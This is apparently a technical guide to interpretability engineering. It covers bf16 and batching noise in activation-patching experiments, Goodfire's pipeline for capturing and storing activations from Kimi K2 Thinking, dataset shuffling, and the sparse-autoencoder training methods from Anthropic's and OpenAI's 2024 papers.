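On a scale where 1 is the effect of patching in the correct activations at all later layers, the steering vectors scored 0.54 and 0.82, and the controls scored 0.10 and −0.14. A length mismatch of about 0.01% is very unlikely to explain that gap. Keeping to the limit was still right, because a tolerance offers little protection if researchers can loosen it after seeing the results.

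The tolerance itself was too tight for bf16. Rounding changes each entry by up to 0.4%. These errors largely cancel over several thousand entries, but the vector's length still typically changes by about 0.00005. The team could have found this beforehand by rounding a few random vectors, then chosen a looser tolerance or run the test in fp32.

### When another expert takes over

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Suppose the model uses eight experts per token, and the eighth and ninth scores are 2.005 and 2.000. In bf16 both become 2.0, and a slightly larger error could reverse their order. If that happens, the token goes through a different MLP, and the resulting change in the residual stream can be much larger than the rounding error that caused it.

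TransformerLens warns that this makes errors in the final logits vary more than in other models. It recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise format.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured how much routing contributes to changes in output tokens when two mixture-of-experts models are compressed. It scored each compressed model twice, once normally and once with the original model's router scores. Changed routing accounted for 7–15% of the changed tokens with 4-bit compression and 48–66% with the much milder 8-bit compression, though some of the 8-bit share may come from exact ties in the bf16 router. Batching causes still smaller errors, so if routing's share keeps growing as errors shrink, routing could also be a main cause of the token changes from batching.

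A researcher can save the experts chosen in the baseline and intervention runs and count how often they differ. Forcing the intervention run to use the baseline's experts removes the jumps caused by switching experts, but it also removes any real effect the intervention has through routing.

### What deterministic settings fix

A random seed fixes the random numbers that a program draws. The seed matters when the program samples tokens, but not when it always takes the most likely one. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects operations that give the same output for the same input, and raises an error where PyTorch has no such operation. Khatri used a fixed seed and deterministic algorithms throughout, but changing the batch size still produced noise.

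| Source of the difference | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of tokens | a fixed seed, if the batch stays the same |
| An operation that varies between identical runs | deterministic algorithms |
| Batch size or other prompts in the batch | batch-invariant kernels |
| Another GPU or library version | nothing reliably; fp32 makes it smaller |

PyTorch's attention implementations are already deterministic in the forward pass. The faster ones are not deterministic in the backward pass by default, so PyTorch's deterministic setting matters more for gradients. With `warn_only=True`, the faster implementations print a warning and stay nondeterministic. Gradients also have a precision problem. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) found that bf16 and fp32 gradients disagree in the lower layers of Gemma-4 on long prompts.

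Running a model in fp32 reduces differences between machines more than any other measure. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition in 12 configurations, varying the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy across configurations was 9.15 points in bf16, 5.74 in fp16 and 0 in fp32. But Zhu and colleagues found that generating entirely in fp32 was 4.2 to 13.1 times slower, and the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model alone take up 32 GB in fp32. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in fp32.

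A script that loads a model in fp32 may not use full fp32 arithmetic. Nvidia GPUs have a faster mode called TF32, which uses only 10 mantissa bits of each input, the same number as fp16. PyTorch leaves it off for matrix multiplication by default, but many scripts turn it on for speed.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much a result varies when nothing of interest has changed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured it by running each sequence alone, then alone again, and then in a batch. The repeat never changed a token, so they could attribute the differences in the batched run to batching. For Qwen2.5-0.5B with a batch of 32, they recorded how much the gap between the top two logits changed over 32,640 predictions:

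| Format | Smallest non-zero change | 99.9% of changes were below | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 times |
| fp16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 times |
| bf16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 times |

About half of the changes in fp16 and bf16 were exactly zero, as expected if rounding hides most small differences and turns the rest into whole steps between values the format can represent.

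The floor also depends on the sequence length. For the instruction-tuned version of the model in bf16, sequences of 512 tokens gave identical results at every batch size tested. At 384 tokens, more than half of the gaps changed with batches of 8 and 16, but none changed with batches of 32. Researchers therefore have to measure the floor with the same batch size and sequence length as the experiment.

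This code does so for the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", where `paris` and `rome` are token numbers and `ids` holds prompts of equal length:

```python
def logit_diffs(ids, size):
    out = []
    with torch.no_grad():
        W = model.get_output_embeddings().weight
        d = W[paris].float() - W[rome].float()
        for part in ids.split(size):
            h = model.base_model(part).last_hidden_state[:, -1]
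            out.append(h.float() @ d)
    return torch.cat(out)

base = logit_diffs(ids, 8)
print((base - logit_diffs(ids, 8)).abs().max())            # repeat: expect 0
print((base - logit_diffs(ids, 1)).abs().quantile(0.99))   # other batch size
```

The function computes the logit difference in fp32 from the final hidden state, because subtracting two bf16 logits between 16 and 32 would give a multiple of 0.125. This method works for models such as GPT-2 and Llama, which have no bias or soft cap on the logits.

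If the repeated run differs from the first, something other than batch size is varying, such as dropout or a forgotten source of randomness. The difference between the two batch sizes shows how much error would come from running the baseline and the intervention in different shapes. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) found a median change of 0.25 in the answer scores of Qwen3-4B between batches of 8 and 1, and a maximum of 1.75. A patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.05 would have an effect too small to distinguish from changes that large. The same study treats differences of up to three questions out of 225 as noise.

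Running the baseline and the intervention in the same batches avoids most of this error. The last batch of a dataset is often smaller than the others, so both runs should split the prompts the same way. Some rounding noise remains, because the intervention changes the numbers that later layers round. Adding a random vector about as long as the rounding error, at the same layer and position as the intervention, shows how large this noise is. If the main effect is only a few times larger than the noise, part of the experiment is worth repeating in fp32.

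Averages and other metrics also need fp32. A running total in bf16 that adds 1 at each step stops at 256, because 257 is halfway between two bf16 values and rounds down to 256. A loop that sums activations over a dataset with `total += h` can stop growing for the same reason.

A saved result should include the GPU model, the library versions, the number formats of the weights and the arithmetic (including whether TF32 was used), the attention implementation, the batch size and the padded length. Without these, another researcher who gets slightly different numbers can't tell whether a bug or rounding caused the difference.

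## Collecting and storing three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes far more activations than a patching or probing experiment. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to train one on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers ran 3 billion tokens of text through the model overnight and saved the residual stream after one layer at every token. They estimate that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for an SAE on a small model. A larger model encodes more concepts and finer distinctions, so its SAE needs more training text.

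### Why Goodfire used a serving engine

Goodfire gives 100 tokens per second as an example of the speed of a naive set-up. At that rate the run would take:

```
3,000,000,000 / 100 = 30,000,000 seconds ≈ 347 days
```

Serving engines are fast because they keep the GPUs busy with many requests at once. The two leading open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, can spread a trillion-parameter model over several GPUs. Goodfire's engineers chose SGLang because they thought they could add activation capture to it with fewer code changes.

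Goodfire also avoided the decode phase when collecting activations. An SAE can be trained on existing text, including text the model wrote earlier, so Goodfire could generate completions first and then feed the finished text back in as a prompt. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so prefill gives the same activations as the original generation, apart from rounding.

Prefill is faster per token than decode because the GPU reads the weights once for many tokens. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* lists 384 experts per layer, of which the router selects 8 for each token. In a prefill pass of 8,192 tokens, the average expert processes 8,192 × 8 / 384 ≈ 171 tokens. In a decode step that produces one token for each of 32 conversations, the average is 0.67, so most of the experts in use process a single token. The GPU has to read the weights of each expert in use from memory in both cases,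 and during decode this reading takes up most of the time.

Some experiments need activations from during generation. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) recorded every layer while the model generated text, to see how its prediction of each token formed. On four A6000 GPUs, average speeds ranged from 17 tokens per second for Qwen3-32B to 28.5 for Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 21, a rate at which 3 billion tokens would take four and a half years. Their set-up handled one prompt at a time on much weaker hardware, so this is not a fair comparison, but it shows why nobody would collect SAE training data that way.

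### How the engine rearranges the text

With continuous batching, SGLang merges requests as they arrive and joins their tokens end to end without padding, so the residual stream has shape (total tokens, 7168) instead of (batch, positions, 7168). An attention mask keeps each document's tokens from attending to tokens in other documents. With chunked prefill, SGLang also splits long documents into pieces and processes them in separate forward passes, which limits the memory each pass needs.

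Suppose a pass has room for only 8 tokens, and documents A, B and C have 5, 12 and 4 tokens:

| Pass | Rows of the captured tensor | Document | Positions in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–4 | A | 0–4 |
| 1 | 5–7 | B | 0–2 |
| 2 | 0–7 | B | 3–10 |
| 3 | 0 | B | 11 |
| 3 | 1–4 | C | 0–3 |

There is no padding, but indexing code written for ordinary batches still selects the wrong values without raising an error. `h[:, -1]` selects one number per token, the same bug that followed the change in Llama's return type. `h[-1]` selects the last row, which in pass 1 is a token near the start of document B.

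### Eight GPUs with parts of one vector

Kimi K2 Thinking is too large for one GPU, so Goodfire split each layer's weights across eight (tensor parallelism). Each GPU computes part of the MLP's output, and the GPUs then add their parts together. A hook that runs before this addition captures an incomplete result.

An example with two GPUs and a residual stream of two numbers shows why the mistake is hard to notice. The stream is (5, 1) before the MLP. The first GPU computes (1, 4) and the second (2, −3):

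```
MLP output:        (1, 4) + (2, −3) = (3, 1)
residual stream:   (5, 1) + (3, 1)  = (8, 2)
```

Each partial result already has the full width, so a shape check can't distinguish the partial result (1, 4) from the true output (3, 1). But inside the MLP, each GPU holds only a slice of the vector, so the shape is visibly too small.

Goodfire captured the residual stream after the engine had added the MLP's complete output to it. At that point all eight GPUs hold the same full vector, so the code doesn't have to gather slices. Only one GPU has to save its copy, which takes an eighth of the storage needed to save all eight.

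### Hooks that fire only during recording

The CPU normally launches each GPU kernel separately, which takes a few microseconds. During decode, a kernel often has so little work that the GPU finishes it and sits idle until the next launch arrives. A CUDA graph removes this idle time by recording a sequence of kernels once and replaying it with a single launch.

Python code runs during the recording but not during the replay, so a hook that appends activations to a list would run only while the engine was starting up. If the hook contains an `if` statement, the graph includes only the branch that Python took during the recording. A hook meant to save activations from some requests would therefore save them from every request or from none.

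Goodfire left CUDA graphs out of its capture code because it only needed prefill, where kernels run long enough that launch times hardly matter. Leaving them out would have slowed decode more.

### From the GPU to the disk

The simplest way to save an activation is to call `h.cpu()` inside the hook. The CPU then waits until the GPU has finished its queued work and copied the tensor. While it waits, it can't launch new kernels, so the GPU runs out of work. Goodfire split the job into steps that run at their own speeds:

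1. The forward pass copies the activation into a staging buffer, which is a block of GPU memory reserved in advance.
2. It adds a small record to a ring buffer in CPU memory. The record contains a reference to the staged tensor, metadata about the tokens, and a CUDA event, which signals when the copy is complete.
3. A second thread takes the record, waits for the event, and copies the tensor to pinned CPU memory.
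4. A third thread separates the documents, labels and compresses their activations, and writes them to disk.

The first step copies the activation because the engine soon reuses the original memory for other calculations. A slow transfer straight from that memory could save numbers from a later layer instead. Copying within the GPU takes well under a millisecond, so it barely delays the forward pass.

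The event is necessary because GPU operations run asynchronously, so the line of Python that starts a copy can return before the copy has begun. A thread that didn't wait could read old activations left in the staging buffer by an earlier batch. They would have the right shape and look normal, but the writer would attach them to the wrong text.

A ring buffer is a fixed set of slots that a program fills in order and then reuses from the beginning. Goodfire's buffer holds only references, so its records are tiny compared with the activations. Pinned memory is CPU memory that the operating system cannot move. Its fixed address lets the GPU transfer data to it directly while the CPU does other work.

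The buffers also absorb short delays. Suppose each forward pass processes 8,192 tokens and produces 117 MB of activations, and the staging pool is 4 GB. The pool can then hold 34 passes, or about 20 seconds of work at the speed Goodfire reached. Pinned memory can cover a longer delay, since servers usually have more CPU memory than spare GPU memory. If the disk is still slow when both are full, the program must pause the model or discard activations. Pausing is safer, because discarding batches leaves gaps in the middle of documents.

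### Tracing a vector to its text

If an SAE feature later responds strongly to a stored activation, a researcher will want to read the text around its token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity on a Small LLaMA (and What Broke Along the Way)*, Pesjak saved a sentence ID, a token index and a token ID with every activation from Llama-3.2-3B. Pesjak came to regard these labels as part of the scientific apparatus, because an activation can't be interpreted without a link to its context.

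In Pesjak's run, the labels were easy to get. Goodfire's writer thread had to work them out from SGLang's scheduling information. For each pass it needs to know which documents are present, how many new tokens each one contributes, and how much of each document earlier passes have covered. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
start = 0
for doc_id, done, n in pieces:       # one entry per document in this pass
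    part = rows[start:start + n]
    save(part, doc_id=doc_id, first_position=done)
    start += n
```

For pass 3 in the example above, `pieces` is `[("B", 11, 1), ("C", 0, 4)]`. Row 2 of the tensor belongs to document C at position 1. Goodfire also saves the index of each chunk, so later programs can put a document's pieces back together.

Goodfire warns that SGLang's metadata fields, such as `seq_lens`, have different meanings in prefill and decode. A wrong length can be hard to notice. If the code used document B's total length so far instead of its number of new tokens, it would try to take 12 rows in pass 3 instead of 1. Python doesn't raise an error when a slice runs past the end of a tensor, so the code would assign all five rows to document B, including the four from document C.

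Prefix caching can cause gaps as well. SGLang keeps the keys and values of recent prompts, and if a new document begins with the same tokens, it skips the forward pass for those tokens. The hook never receives their activations, so the first row it receives is not position 0. This is common with chat data, where thousands of conversations may open with the same instructions. Missing these duplicates matters little for an SAE, but the code has to either count the skipped tokens in `done` or turn the cache off.

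One inexpensive test of the labels is to move the capture point to the embedding layer for a short trial run. Kimi encodes position inside attention, so the embedding of a token depends only on its ID. Every saved vector should be identical to the embedding matrix's row for the token that its label points to:

```python
assert (vectors == embedding[token_ids]).all()
```

This test would almost immediately catch an off-by-one error in splitting the batch or stitching the chunks. It can't confirm that the real run captures the right layer, so the researcher should also run a few documents alone and compare their activations with the stored ones. In bf16, differences of about 1% are normal, judging by the probe experiments in the previous section.

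### Checking the reported numbers

Goodfire reports a compressed size of about 33 TB, a speed of 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU node, and a six-hour run on ten nodes. NVIDIA's page confirms that the model's width is 7,168. Assuming 2 bytes per number, the figures fit together:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | 7,168 × 2 bytes | 14.3 KB |
| All vectors, uncompressed | 3 billion × 14.3 KB | 43 TB |
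| Speed of ten nodes | 10 × 14,000 | 140,000 tokens per second |
| Length of the run | 3 billion / 140,000 | 21,429 seconds, or 5.95 hours |
| Data leaving the GPUs, per node | 14,000 × 14.3 KB | 201 MB per second |

Compression to 33 TB leaves 12.3 of the original 16 bits per number, which is plausible for lossless compression of bf16. The sign and the seven mantissa bits look almost random, so they hardly compress. But most entries of an activation are similar in size, so nearly all of them use one of a few exponent values, and a good code can store the eight exponent bits in about four. Goodfire doesn't state the number format, but 8-bit numbers would have taken only 21.5 TB even before compression.

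The rate in the last row of the table is only about one percent of what the connection between a modern GPU and its CPU can carry, which is tens of gigabytes per second. The pipeline's main benefit is therefore that the forward pass never has to wait for a transfer. The volume of data would only become a problem with more layers. Saving all 61 layers would produce 12 GB per second on each node and about 2 PB on disk.

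Goodfire writes that a more naive approach on the same ten nodes would have taken close to a week, about 28 times as long. The post doesn't describe that approach. It also doesn't give SGLang's speed without activation capture, so readers can't tell how much the capture slowed the engine.

### Storing activations or computing them again

Instead of storing a 33 TB dataset, one can run the language model during SAE training and discard each activation after use. *Language Model SAEs*, an open-source training library, supports this streaming design. SAELens, another library, can make it simple for the user. In its *training saes*, one configuration covers both the language model and the SAE, and a single runner does the training.

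The choice depends mostly on how often researchers will use the same activations. Let C be the cost of computing them once and M the cost of storing them for a month:

```
storing:       C + months × M
recomputing:   runs × C
```

Goodfire's run used 80 GPUs for 5.95 hours, or 476 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, C is about $1,430. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, M is $660. Streaming is cheaper for a single training run. Two runs in the same month cost $2,090 with storage and $2,860 without. Five runs over three months cost $3,410 with storage and $7,150 without. SAEs that train at the same time can share one stream and count as a single run, but researchers often choose the settings of the next SAE after looking at the last one.

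Storing activations saves more computation per byte for large models than for small ones. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi uses 32 billion parameters per token, so it performs about 4.5 million operations for every byte of activation it produces. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and a width of 768, so it performs about 160,000 operations per byte. Recomputing a byte of activation therefore takes 28 times as much computation in Kimi as in GPT-2 small, and a researcher working with a model that small will rarely need to store anything.

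Saving more layers makes recomputing more attractive again, because one forward pass computes all of them. Storing the 2 PB for all 61 of Kimi's layers would cost about $40,000 a month at the same assumed price, while recomputing them would still cost $1,430. Desai and colleagues calculated that saving every layer of a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 takes 1.97 GB of memory for a single completion of 1,500 tokens, or 5.9 GB if the outputs of attention and the MLP are saved too.

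Even so, the largest public collection of SAEs was trained on stored activations. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that making Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 PB, more than 3,000 times the size of Goodfire's dataset. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes skip-transcoders, which are sparse networks that learn to imitate a part of the model instead of rebuilding its activations. Training so many networks at once would take an enormous number of GPUs. With stored activations, a team can train them in any order and repeat the runs that fail. At $20 per terabyte per month, however, storing 110 PB would cost $2.2 million a month, so this design makes most sense for an organisation that owns its data centres or deletes each layer's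 activations once it has finished with them.

Stored data also makes comparisons cleaner, because two SAEs can train on exactly the same numbers. A streaming run may round differently if the batch shape or the GPU changes. But the trainer has to read stored data quickly enough. It would need to read 2 GB per second to consume vectors as fast as Goodfire produced them. *training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* describes a small run on Amazon's cloud that used several processes to download cached activations in parallel. Python processes don't normally share memory, so the downloaders wrote to one large shared buffer that the training process read from.

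The code that loads activations can also introduce errors. In Pesjak's project, the validation code ignored the batch size in the settings and loaded whole files of about 81,000 vectors. Changing the batch size therefore seemed to make no difference, and Pesjak at first mistook this for a finding about SAEs. Printing the shapes of the first training and validation batches would have exposed the bug.

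### Why the order matters

Goodfire's writer saves each document's activations together, which makes text easy to look up but is a poor order for training. Training adjusts the SAE after each batch on the assumption that the batch is a random sample of the data. Activations from one document resemble each other because the text shares a topic, language and style. A batch from a few documents therefore shifts the SAE towards those documents, and the next batch shifts it towards different ones.

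A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. If a batch has n vectors, each shares its document with k others in the batch, and vectors from the same document have correlation r, then the batch average is only as precise as that of this many independent vectors:

```
effective size = n / (1 + k r)
```

For a batch of 4,096 vectors from four documents of 1,024 tokens, k is 1,023. If r is 0.1, the effective size is about 40. After a perfect shuffle of 3 billion vectors, k is almost zero and the effective size is about 4,096. The true correlation depends on the model and the layer, but even r = 0.01 would reduce the unshuffled batch to an effective size of about 365.

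### Mixing with a buffer

A streaming run can't shuffle the whole dataset, because most of the activations don't exist yet. It can approximate a shuffle with a mixing buffer, which holds activations from many documents. The trainer shuffles the buffer, trains on half of it, refills that half with new activations, and shuffles again:

```python
buf = take(stream, N)                     # the next N activations
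while stream.has(N // 2):
    buf = buf[torch.randperm(N)]
    for batch in buf[:N // 2].split(4096):
        train(batch)
    buf[:N // 2] = take(stream, N // 2)
```

After the loop, the trainer has to use up what remains in the buffer. Each vector has a 50% chance of leaving the buffer in each round. On average, half of a document's vectors leave in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third, so the document is spread over many batches.

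With N = 1,048,576, the buffer holds roughly as many vectors as 1,024 documents of 1,024 tokens. In a batch of 4,096, each vector shares its document with about four others, and with r = 0.1 the effective batch size is about 2,900. For Kimi, the buffer takes 15 GB, and memory use briefly doubles when the shuffling line makes a copy. A buffer ten times as large would fit in the CPU memory of many servers and raise the effective batch size to about 3,900.

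A buffer mixes only documents that are close together in the stream. If a dataset has all its English text first and all its code afterwards, the SAE will still train on one and then the other. Shuffling the documents before running the model fixes this. The shuffle is easy because 3 billion token IDs take up only 12 GB at 4 bytes each.

### Shuffling 100 TB in two passes

Anthropic has worked with datasets too large to shuffle on one machine. One of its job advertisements lists a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of activations as a typical project for its interpretability engineers. Strad, summarising a discussion among the company's researchers, writes that shuffling increasingly slowed their experiments as the models grew, until a redesign was worth the time.

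Anthropic described how it redesigned its shuffle of activations in a 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to OwnYourAI.com's summary of the post, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the team had to shuffle 100 TB of activations. The first version reread the entire dataset for every chunk of shuffled output, which took days. The team replaced it with a shuffle in several passes.

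Suppose each job can hold 100 GB in memory, so that the output consists of 1,000 chunks. The first method reads 100 TB for each chunk, or 100 PB in total. A two-pass shuffle works as follows:

1. Each of 1,000 jobs reads a different 100 GB block of the dataset. It assigns every vector at random to one of 1,000 piles and writes a separate file of about 100 MB for each pile.
2. Each of 1,000 new jobs collects the 1,000 files that belong to one pile. Together they come to about 100 GB, so the job can shuffle them in memory and write the result as one chunk of the output.

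After the two passes, every order of the dataset is equally likely. The passes read 200 TB and write 200 TB. If the storage system handles 100 GB per second of combined reads and writes, they take a little over an hour, compared with more than 11 days for the first method.

The method's limit is the number of intermediate files, which is already a million in this example. A larger dataset needs another pass, in which the jobs first divide the data into big piles and then shuffle each pile with the two-pass method. If every job can write to at most 1,000 piles, the largest possible dataset is:

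```
100 GB × 1000^(passes − 1)
```

One pass can shuffle 100 GB, two can shuffle 100 TB and three can shuffle 100 PB. Each additional pass reads and writes all the data again.

The labels have to move with the vectors if anyone wants to trace the vectors after the shuffle. A document ID and a position, stored as two 64-bit integers, take 16 bytes per vector. That adds 48 GB for 3 billion vectors, which is negligible next to 33 TB. Alternatively, a team can leave the labels out of the shuffled copy and keep the original files for looking up text, but this means storing everything twice.

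Fully shuffling a dataset the size of Goodfire's is worth the effort mainly if many training runs will use it, because each run can then read the files in order without a buffer. For one or two runs, shuffling the documents beforehand and using a large mixing buffer gives batches that are nearly as well mixed, with much less work.

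## Training sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet activations

In spring 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first SAEs with millions of features for production language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Both language models are long out of date, but most SAE training code still uses methods from these two papers.

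### The equations

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the active features. Anthropic's version was:

```
z    = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec z + b_dec
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i z_i |d_i|
```

Here x is the language model's activation, z the list of feature activations and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of W_dec is d_i, the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once. Anthropic set λ to 5 and got fewer than 300 active features per token.

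The factor |d_i| prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty merely by rescaling. Without it, doubling d_i and halving z_i would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest encoder outputs for each token:

```
z    = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))
x̂    = W_dec z + b_pre
loss = |x − x̂|²
```

One reason for using TopK was that an L1 penalty makes features too weak. Suppose an activation contains 4 units of a feature whose direction has length 1. If the autoencoder gives the feature a value of z, the loss is (4 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 4 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the feature's value is 3.5 instead of 4, and a feature with a true strength below 0.5 never turns on. TopK doesn't have this bias, and it lets researchers set the number of active features directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. But it gives every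 token exactly k features, however complicated the token is, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not optimal.

### Input scale and starting weights

The effect of setting λ = 5 depends on the scale of the activations. If the activations were ten times as long, the squared error would grow by a factor of 100 but the penalty only by a factor of 10, so λ = 5 would have the effect that λ = 0.5 has at the original scale. Anthropic multiplied all activations by one number, chosen so that their average squared length equalled the width of the residual stream. OpenAI subtracted the mean of each activation vector's entries from that vector, then rescaled each vector to length 1.

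OpenAI's team also initialized each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to point in the same direction. The feature then responds to activations that contain its direction and adds that direction to the reconstruction, so it is useful from the first step. If the two vectors pointed in unrelated directions, most of what the feature added at first would be noise. The team set b_pre to the geometric median of a sample of activations, a kind of average that a few huge vectors barely affect.

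### Sparse kernels for 16 million features

With n features, an activation of width d and a batch of B tokens, one training step consists of six large calculations. In a simple implementation, each takes about n × d multiplications per token. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU kernels that skip inactive features:

| Calculation | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | n d | n d |
| Reconstruction | n d | k d |
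| Gradient for the decoder weights | n d | k d |
| Gradient for the feature activations | n d | k d |
| Gradient for the encoder weights | n d | k d |
| Gradient for b_pre | n d | n d / B |

The last row is cheap because the code first adds up the gradients over the batch and multiplies by the encoder weights only once. With 16 million features, k = 32 and OpenAI's usual batch of 131,072 tokens, the totals are:

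```
dense:    6 × 16,000,000 × d                       =  96,000,000 d
sparse:  (16,000,000 + 4 × 32 + 16,000,000/B) × d  ≈  16,000,250 d
```

Four of the calculations need 500,000 times less compute, but the whole step needs only six times less, because the code still has to calculate all 16 million encoder outputs to find the 32 largest.

The same idea works in ordinary PyTorch:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

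def sae(x):                                    # x: (tokens, d)
    pre = (x - b_pre) @ W_enc                  # (tokens, n): the dense step
    value, unit = pre.relu().topk(k, dim=-1)   # (tokens, k) each
    return b_pre + F.embedding_bag(
        unit, W_dec, per_sample_weights=value, mode="sum")
```

In this code `W_dec` has one row per feature, so the numbers for each feature's direction are adjacent in memory. OpenAI's kernels used this layout too, because GPUs read adjacent numbers faster.

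Sparsity also saves memory. The encoder outputs for one batch, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up 131,072 × 16 million × 2 bytes, or 4.2 TB. The 32 values and indices that the code keeps for each token take up about 25 MB in total.

### Splitting the features across GPUs

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width. If it were 10,000, the SAE would have 320 billion weights. The Adam optimiser stores two more numbers for each weight, so the total in fp32 would be 3.8 TB. Gao and colleagues split the features 512 ways, so each GPU would hold 31,250 features and 7.5 GB.

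The GPUs then have to identify the top k features overall. Suppose k is 2, the two largest outputs on one GPU are 9 and 7, and those on another are 3 and 2. The top two are 9 and 7, but taking the largest from each GPU would keep 9 and 3. The GPUs therefore exchange their top candidates before decoding. To limit the traffic, OpenAI capped the number of candidates from each GPU at about twice its average share.

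Splitting layers across GPUs was not useful because a sparse autoencoder has only two layers. Large batches helped by spreading communication overhead over more tokens. Earlier projects typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. In tests on GPT-2 small, batch size had little effect on the final error once the other settings were adjusted to match.

### Choosing the size and training length

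The computation needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. Both teams trained many small SAEs, fitted formulas to the results, and used those formulas to plan the large runs. Anthropic found that as the available computation increased, the best number of features and the best number of steps both grew, with the number of features growing somewhat faster.

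In the 2025 conference version of the OpenAI paper, Gao and colleagues give this fit for the best error at a given budget, where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's:

```
error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)
```

Always predicting the average activation would give an error of 1. Raising C a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, lowers the error from 0.31 to 0.24.

A separate formula covers SAEs trained until they stop improving:

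```
error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n)
      + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)
```

The second line doesn't depend on n, so it is the error that would remain however many features the SAE had:

| Features | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Quadrupling k lowers the error more than multiplying the number of features by 16, and takes far less compute. But a token with 128 active features is harder to interpret than one with 32, so the SAE with the lowest error is not necessarily the best choice. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but those features would explain nothing.

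For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to reach this final error grew as n^0.65. An SAE with 16 times as many features therefore needs about 6 times as many tokens and 97 times as much computation. The highest workable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/√n. Training the 16-million-feature SAE to this point would have taken too much computation, so OpenAI predicted the table's entries for that size.

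### Dead features

A dead feature is one that has stopped activating. When a feature's output is zero, the gradients of its encoder and decoder weights are also zero, so ordinary training can't revive it unless changes elsewhere happen to make it activate again. Dead features are a bigger problem in large SAEs, where the few active features are selected from a larger pool.

Both teams counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens:

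| SAE | Features | Dead | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, small | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Anthropic, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Anthropic, large | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| OpenAI | 16 million | 7% | 14.9 million |

OpenAI's SAE had more working features than Anthropic's largest, with less than half the total.

The count of dead features also includes some that work but rarely activate. If a feature activates on average once every r tokens, the chance of missing it in a sample of 10 million tokens is about exp(−10,000,000 / r). That is 0.005% for r = 1 million, 37% for r = 10 million and 90% for r = 100 million. Other studies use different thresholds. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) counts a feature as dead if it doesn't activate in 1,000 training steps, which is about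 4 million tokens with a batch size of 4,096 but 131 million with OpenAI's batch size. Death rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were measured over a similar number of tokens.

One remedy is resampling, in which the training code stops periodically and gives dead features new weights, usually pointing towards activations that the SAE rebuilds badly. Gao and colleagues did this four times per run for the ReLU SAEs that they trained on GPT-2 small as a comparison. For their own SAEs they used an auxiliary loss, which asks dead features to explain what the live ones missed:

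```
e    = x − x̂
ê    = W_dec z_dead
loss = |x − x̂|² + (1/32) |e − ê|²
```

Here z_dead holds the 512 dead features with the highest encoder outputs. The extra term gives them a gradient even though they aren't used in the normal reconstruction, and it adds about 10% to the computation. In tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. The auxiliary loss and the matching starting directions produced most of the improvement. At large scale the auxiliary loss occasionally became NaN, and the code then set it to zero.

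### Checks during training

Variance explained measures how much better the reconstruction is than always predicting the average activation:

```
variance explained = 1 − mean(|x − x̂|²) / mean(|x − mean(x)|²)
```

Anthropic's three SAEs all explained at least 65%.

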